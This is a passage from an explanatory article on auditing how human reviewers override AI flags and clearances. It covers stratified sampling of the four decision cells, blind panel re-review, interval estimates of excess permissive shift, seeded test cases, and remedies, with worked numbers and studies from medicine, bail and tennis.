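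Asking for reasons can also change the decisions. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for a trial on antibiotic prescribing, uses this effect deliberately. Its prompt to justify a prescription signals to doctors that they shouldn't be writing it. A reason field that appears only when someone overrides the AI sends the same signal about overriding. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those that uphold the AI's output, would avoid this.

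### Counting the overrides

| | Final: flag | Final: clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: flag | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| AI: clear | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| Total | 880 | 9,120 | 10,000 |

Reviewers overturned 30% of flags (300 cases) and 2% of clearances (180 cases). The net shift is 180 − 300 = −120 cases, or −1.2% of all cases, so review made the decisions more permissive. Whether that was right depends on how many of the AI's flags and clearances were wrong.

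### Sampling all four cells

To find out, the auditor needs a sample from each of the four cells. Samples often come only from the overrides. Alsaidan and colleagues had two pharmacists check 307 overridden alerts, but none of the roughly 215,000 alerts that doctors had accepted.

It is better to sample each cell separately than to draw a simple random sample from the whole log. If the auditor can judge 760 cases, a simple random sample would contain about 670 upheld clearances but only 23 overturned flags and 14 overturned clearances. Sampling by cell can instead provide 100 overturned flags, 100 upheld flags, 60 overturned clearances and 500 upheld clearances. Each sampled case then represents a known number of cases in the log. An overturned flag counts for 3 cases, for example, and an upheld clearance for 17.64.

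Omitting these weights can noticeably change the result. Alsaidan and colleagues sampled about 37 overrides of each common alert type, although duplicate-drug alerts alone made up 79% of all overrides. They judged 79.5% of their sample appropriate. Weighting each type by its share of all overrides raises the figure to about 87%.

Upheld clearances can include serious errors, even though they are the dullest cases to check. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* covers 99,013 mammograms. The first reader recalled 2,928 women for tests. A second reader, who didn't know the first one's decisions, recalled another 612, and 82 of those had cancer. Errors like these are hard to catch by sampling. A random sample of 500 from the 96,000 or so mammograms that the first reader cleared would probably have included none of the 82. Finding no errors in a sample of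 that size shows only that the error rate is probably below about 0.6%.

### Blind re-review

A panel then judges each sampled case without knowing what the AI or the first reviewer decided, because the AI's output influences the people who check it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts, some with suggestions from a language model. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which made their labels more like the model's. Grading the model against those labels raised its score for some categories by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A panel that sees the AI's output will therefore overestimate both the AI's accuracy and how often the overrides were wrong.

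The first reviewer's decision has a similar effect. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* analysed a trial with 1,119,191 women in England. Second readers were more likely to recall a woman if they could see that the first reader had recalled her. Hiding the first reader's decision lowered the odds of recall by about 8% overall, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. The panel shouldn't learn who made the decision either. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that, in 83,265 Scottish screening examinations, second readers agreed more often with first readers who were more experienced than themselves.

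*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) used a protocol that an override audit could copy. Three reviewers each judged 400 randomly chosen items without seeing the model's judgments or each other's answers until they had finished. They then settled their disagreements and recorded their reasons. An audit panel can still learn from the AI's output after making its own judgments. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators saw the model's answer only after recording their own, so it couldn't influence their first judgment, but the researchers could still study where the model went wrong.

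Blinding is often incomplete. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* hid each doctor's override rate from the reviewers of 300 of the doctors' decisions, but the reviewers knew that every case was an override and that some came from frequent overriders. Shuffling cases from all four cells together prevents this.

In the example, about 24% of the sampled cases deserve a flag, compared with about 10% of all cases. People tend to notice more problems when problems are common, so the panel may judge the sample more strictly than it would judge an ordinary day's cases. Panel members should see only what the reviewer could have known at the time, because someone who knows that a case ended badly will find it hard to call the decision reasonable.

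### From the sample to the excess shift

| Cell | Cases | Reviewer right in sample | Estimated errors left | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned flags | 300 | 60 of 100 | 120 too permissive | 91 to 151 |
| Upheld flags | 700 | 90 of 100 | 70 too strict | 34 to 123 |
| Overturned clearances | 180 | 50 of 60 | 30 too strict | 15 to 51 |
| Upheld clearances | 8,820 | 495 of 500 | 88 too permissive | 29 to 204 |

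The same figures give the AI's error counts without human review. It would have made 250 wrong flags (the 180 that reviewers rightly overturned plus the 70 they wrongly upheld) and 238 misses (the 150 that reviewers caught plus the 88 they didn't).

| | Too strict | Too permissive | Total errors | Strict minus permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 250 | 238 | 488 | +12 |
| After review | 100 | 208 | 308 | −108 |

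Review removed more than a third of the errors, but it skewed the rest toward missed flags. The warranted shift was 238 − 250 = −12 cases and the net shift was −120, so the excess shift was −108. About 988 cases should have been flagged, but only 880 were flagged after review.

Most of the excess shift comes from reviewers' wrong overrides, which removed 120 correct flags and added 30 wrong ones, for a contribution of −90. The AI errors that reviewers left alone, 70 wrong flags and 88 misses, contribute the remaining −18.

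### How certain the estimate is

The panel found 5 misses among 500 upheld clearances, a rate of 1%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.33% to about 2.3%. At the lower end, the chance of finding five or more misses would be 2.5%, as would the chance of finding five or fewer at the upper end. Multiplying both ends by 8,820 gives roughly 30 to 200 missed cases.

To get an interval for the excess shift, the auditor can combine the four intervals in the table. The lower end uses the distances from the estimates of strict errors down to their lower limits (36 and 15) and from the estimates of permissive errors up to their upper limits (31 and 116). The square root of the sum of their squares is 126, and subtracting this from the estimated excess shift of −108 gives about −235. The same method with the opposite limits gives an upper end of about −20.

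The 116 comes from the upheld clearances and accounts for most of the interval's width. If the auditor knew the number of misses in that cell exactly, the interval would shrink to about −158 to −44. Knowing the other three cells exactly would narrow it only to about −224 to −49. Dividing the 760 judgments differently would barely help, because the most precise split would put about 512 of them in that cell, and the example already puts 500 there.

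So the reviewers almost certainly leaned towards clearing cases, but the organisation can't be sure that the lean exceeds its tolerance of 50. It can be more confident about two other results, since neither depends on the upheld clearances. Review prevented about 180 errors, give or take 67. The −90 from wrong overrides is accurate to within about 33.

### Choosing which cases to check

The auditor can use the AI's scores to audit the largest cell with fewer checks. Suppose 820 of the 8,820 upheld clearances scored close to the flagging threshold and include 70 of the 88 misses. The auditor could check 200 of the 820 and 300 of the other 8,000, counting each case in the first group as 4.1 cases and each in the second as 26.7. The estimate from these 500 cases would be about as precise as one from 1,040 chosen at random. An auditor who checked only the cases near the threshold would not find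 the other 18 misses.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a self-adjusting method. An expert checks every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a random share of the rest. Each error the expert finds moves the threshold. Suppose the organisation wants at most 10% of errors to go unchecked and spot-checks 5% of confident decisions. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 17 steps, since it probably represents many others that nobody checked. An error found below the threshold lowers it by a tenth of a step. Over time, the share of errors that go unchecked settles near 10%, even if the scores are poor or the AI changes.

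The method audits an AI's decisions, but an organisation could apply it to decisions that reviewers have upheld. Its batch version would suit a monthly audit. The guarantee assumes that the expert is always right. Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on existing data sets, such as one of 7,040 responses to harmful requests, where the share of escaped errors stayed close to the target.

Other methods for choosing cases can miss directional bias. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that sends people the parts of a judgment that an AI's scores predict least well. If an AI always scores papers two points higher than a human would, subtracting two points predicts the human scores perfectly, so the rule gives no reason to send anything to a person. A rule like this saves reviewers' time, but an auditor looking for directional bias still needs a random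 sample.

### Reviewers, groups and periods

An overall excess shift of −108 could be the sum of −150 for one group of people and +42 for another, so the auditor should repeat the calculation for each group and period that matters. The sample is too small to break down in many ways, since 20 reviewers would have an average of only five overturned flags each.

Random assignment of cases solves much of this problem because it gives every reviewer a similar mix of cases and AI errors, and therefore about the same warranted shift. Apart from chance, any difference between two reviewers' net shifts is then a difference in their excess shifts, which the auditor can calculate from the log without re-reviewing any cases. Where assignment is only nearly random, as among the bail judges, the auditor has to compare reviewers within the same work shift and type of case.

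Chance still matters for individual reviewers. Suppose each of the 20 handles 500 cases and one of them has a net shift of −4.2%, compared with the average of −1.2%. With so few overrides per person, luck alone gives each figure a standard error of about one percentage point. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, review the usual remedy, which is to pull each noisy estimate towards the average:

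adjusted estimate = average + w × (reviewer's estimate − average)

w = true variance / (true variance + variance due to chance)

The true variance is the variance of the reviewers' estimates minus the part due to chance. If the reviewers' net shifts have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, their variance is about 2. About half of that is due to chance, so w is about 0.5, and the adjusted estimate for this reviewer is −2.7%. With 2,000 cases, w would be about 0.8 and the estimate −3.6%. The reviewer's excess shift is the adjusted estimate minus the warranted shift of −0.12%.

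Shrinking improves decisions about a group of reviewers, such as which of them to offer training. Hull and Kolesár advise against it for some other purposes. An auditor who wants to know how much reviewers differ, or whether experience predicts their lean, should estimate that directly. An auditor investigating one reviewer should also use that reviewer's own figures.

The simple formula also assumes that reviewers with many cases don't differ systematically from those with few. *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) warns that when this assumption fails, shrinking the estimates can lead to worse decisions than leaving them alone. The assumption would have failed in the lung-clot study, where the radiologists with the fewest scans overturned clearances far more often than the busiest did. An auditor there should have shrunk each radiologist's figure towards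 the average for those with a similar workload.

### Seeded cases

Another way to measure reviewers is to slip in test cases whose answers the organisation already knows. Airports do this by adding images of bombs, guns and knives to the X-rays of real bags. When a screener reports one, the system reveals that it was a test, and the screener checks the bag again without the added image.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. Results from about 100 tests per person had a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences. The standard formula, which fitted their data, gives about 170 tests per person for a reliability of 0.8 and nearly 400 for 0.9. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the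 person. The scores also predicted who would catch real prohibited items that undercover testers carried through the checkpoint.

Few organisations could test individuals this thoroughly. The airport put a test image in about 3% of bags. At that rate, a reviewer with 500 cases a year would need nearly seven years to see 100 tests. But a team of 20 such reviewers would see 300 in a year, which is enough to measure the team's directional bias.

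To measure lean, the tests must include right and wrong flags as well as right and wrong clearances. Airports that add only dangerous items learn how many of them screeners miss, but not how often screeners raise false alarms. Some systems also show whole images of harmless bags, so airports can measure both and use d′ and c to separate skill from threshold.

People can recognise tests that look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged that about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Tests can also change the behaviour they measure, because people find rare problems more easily when they see them more often. The organisation must remove each test before anyone acts on it.

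### Hiding the output from some reviewers

To find out what reviewers would have decided without the AI, an organisation can hide the output in a random share of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, did this in the trial of the Public Safety Assessment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review describes. In Dane County, Wisconsin, chance decided whether the judge saw the recommendation:

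| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge more lenient than the tool | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the tool | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The right-hand column is what an ordinary override log would contain. It shows a net shift of −9.7%, as if judges had looked at the recommendations and softened them. But judges who saw no recommendation set cash bail just as often. Seeing the tool's advice made them agree with it more, in both directions, and left their overall strictness unchanged. (By these figures, judges who saw the recommendations followed them about 75% of the time. The review's figure of 70% matches the rate for judges who didn't see them.)

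This design also helps with missing outcomes. Out of every 100 people, let D be the number detained, R the number released who then offend, and M the number who would offend if everyone were released. Nobody knows M. Of the people detained, M − R would have offended, so D − (M − R) were detained needlessly. Adding the R mistaken releases gives:

total errors = D + 2R − M

Cases are assigned to the groups at random, so M is about the same in both and cancels out when the auditor subtracts one total from the other. If showing the output raises D from 25 to 26 and lowers R from 11 to 10, errors fall by one per 100 cases. The excess shift is D − M, so it rises by the same amount as D.

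Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, warn that details of an experiment's design can induce cognitive biases in the decision-makers and so change the size of the effect. A reviewer who sees the AI's output only occasionally may pay it more attention than one who always sees it. Where hiding the output could be dangerous, as with an alert about a severe allergy, the organisation should let reviewers decide first and then show them the output.

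### When the panel is wrong too

The audit treats the panel's judgment as the truth, so even a very accurate panel can badly distort the results where errors are rare. If the panel mistakenly finds a problem in 1% of sound clearances, it will report about five misses in 500 clearances even when there are none. In the example, those false misses would account for every miss in the largest cell, and the excess shift would be only −20. The organisation can estimate the panel's error rates by including cases with known answers among those it reviews, or by having a second panel judge some of the same cases, including ones where the first panel found nothing wrong.

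A panel from the same department may also share the reviewers' bias. If everyone there is too lenient, the panel will approve overrides of flags that should have stood, and the audit will understate how permissive the reviewers are. A finding of −108 from such a panel would still be evidence of a permissive bias, but a finding of zero would be only weak evidence that the reviewers are unbiased. Agreement among panel members doesn't rule out a shared bias. The auditor can have outsiders check part of the sample and, if later outcomes exist, use them to check all of it.

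In some fields there is no agreed truth, and whether a post is hateful or a plan is good enough may depend on who is judging. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* kept unresolved disagreements separate from cases where the correct answer was "unknown". An override audit can do the same and report a range. Suppose the panel was split on 25 of the 100 overturned flags, and a bare majority had put 10 of them among the 60 right decisions and 15 among the 40 wrong ones. Depending on how those 25 are counted, the number of wrong decisions ranges from 25 to 50, and the excess shift from −63 to −138. The reviewers lean the same way across the whole range. If the range had included zero, the organisation would have had to settle its rules before it could accuse anyone of bias.

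### Reviewers who know they are being watched

Checking people's decisions can change the direction of their errors, as it did in professional tennis. From 2006, players could challenge a call, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye would settle it on a screen in front of the crowd. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares officials' first calls with and without this review. With review, mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points for balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, while mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points for balls up to 20 mm inside it.

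The likely reason is that the two mistakes had different consequences for officials. Overturning a wrong "in" call settles the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which can start another argument. Officials apparently shifted towards wrong "in" calls because they were easier to correct, though their overall accuracy didn't get worse. Tournaments didn't adopt the system at random, and the data include only 109 matches without it. However, officials also changed their calls within a match after a public reversal, shifting away from the kind of mistake that had been overturned.

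An audit that examines only overrides gives reviewers a similar incentive: upholding the AI becomes the safe choice, and some may stop overriding it. In the example, that would eliminate nearly all of the lean and raise errors from 308 to 488. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing agreements as well as disagreements, and making sure that overriding the system doesn't hurt reviewers' careers. An auditor can also compare override rates before and after the audit's announcement. A sudden fall with the same model and kinds of cases suggests that reviewers are protecting themselves.

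### Choosing a remedy

Removing the lean and reducing errors are different goals. These are some changes the organisation in the example could make to how reviewers handle the AI's output:

| Change | Too strict | Too permissive | Total errors | Excess shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 208 | 308 | −108 |
| Forbid overturning flags | 280 | 88 | 368 | +192 |
| Overturn 100 fewer flags, at random | 160 | 168 | 328 | −8 |
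| Overturn 100 fewer flags, 70 of which deserved to stand | 130 | 138 | 268 | −8 |
| Require a second opinion before overturning a flag | 118 | 148 | 266 | −30 |

The last row assumes that second reviewers stop half of the wrong overrides and a tenth of the right ones. In the third row, the lean nearly disappears, but there are more errors than before. A general instruction to be stricter could have this result if reviewers can't tell which of their overrides are doubtful.

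If wrong overrides cluster in borderline cases and reviewers are otherwise good at telling right outputs from wrong ones, the reviewers probably need a different threshold. The organisation should tell them how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, because each reviewer may have been guessing. For forecasts and other numerical outputs, it can use regression to correct the size of reviewers' changes without asking them to work differently.

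If wrong overrides share a cause, such as counting a drug problem again when the score already includes it, reviewers need to know what the system has taken into account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training reviewers on outputs that are known to be wrong. Training should also include outputs that look wrong but are right, or reviewers may learn to reject more.

If the bias grows when a mistake would become public, or when an override takes more work than an approval, incentives are probably the cause, and explaining the rules again won't help much. The organisation has to make overrides and approvals equally easy to record and defend.

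If most overrides in one direction are right, the model needs fixing. In the example, reviewers rightly overturned 180 flags, nearly a fifth of the total. If many of these were alike, giving the model the information it lacked would save everyone work. The old override rates wouldn't apply to the new model, so the audit would have to start again with a fresh sample.

One policy may not suit every reviewer. Angelova and colleagues point out that following the tool more strictly would help most of the judges they studied but would waste the abilities of the best tenth. They also trained a model to predict judges' release decisions from the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed the model's imitation of them, so they must have been using useful information missing from the records. The weaker judges did worse than the model's imitation of them, which suggests that what they added was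 mostly noise.

In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the better ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford. An organisation could teach its weaker reviewers to consider the factors its better ones use, and require those who don't improve to get a second opinion. It should first try any such change on a random half of its cases, because if it applied the change to all of them, a fall in the excess shift could also come from a change in the cases.
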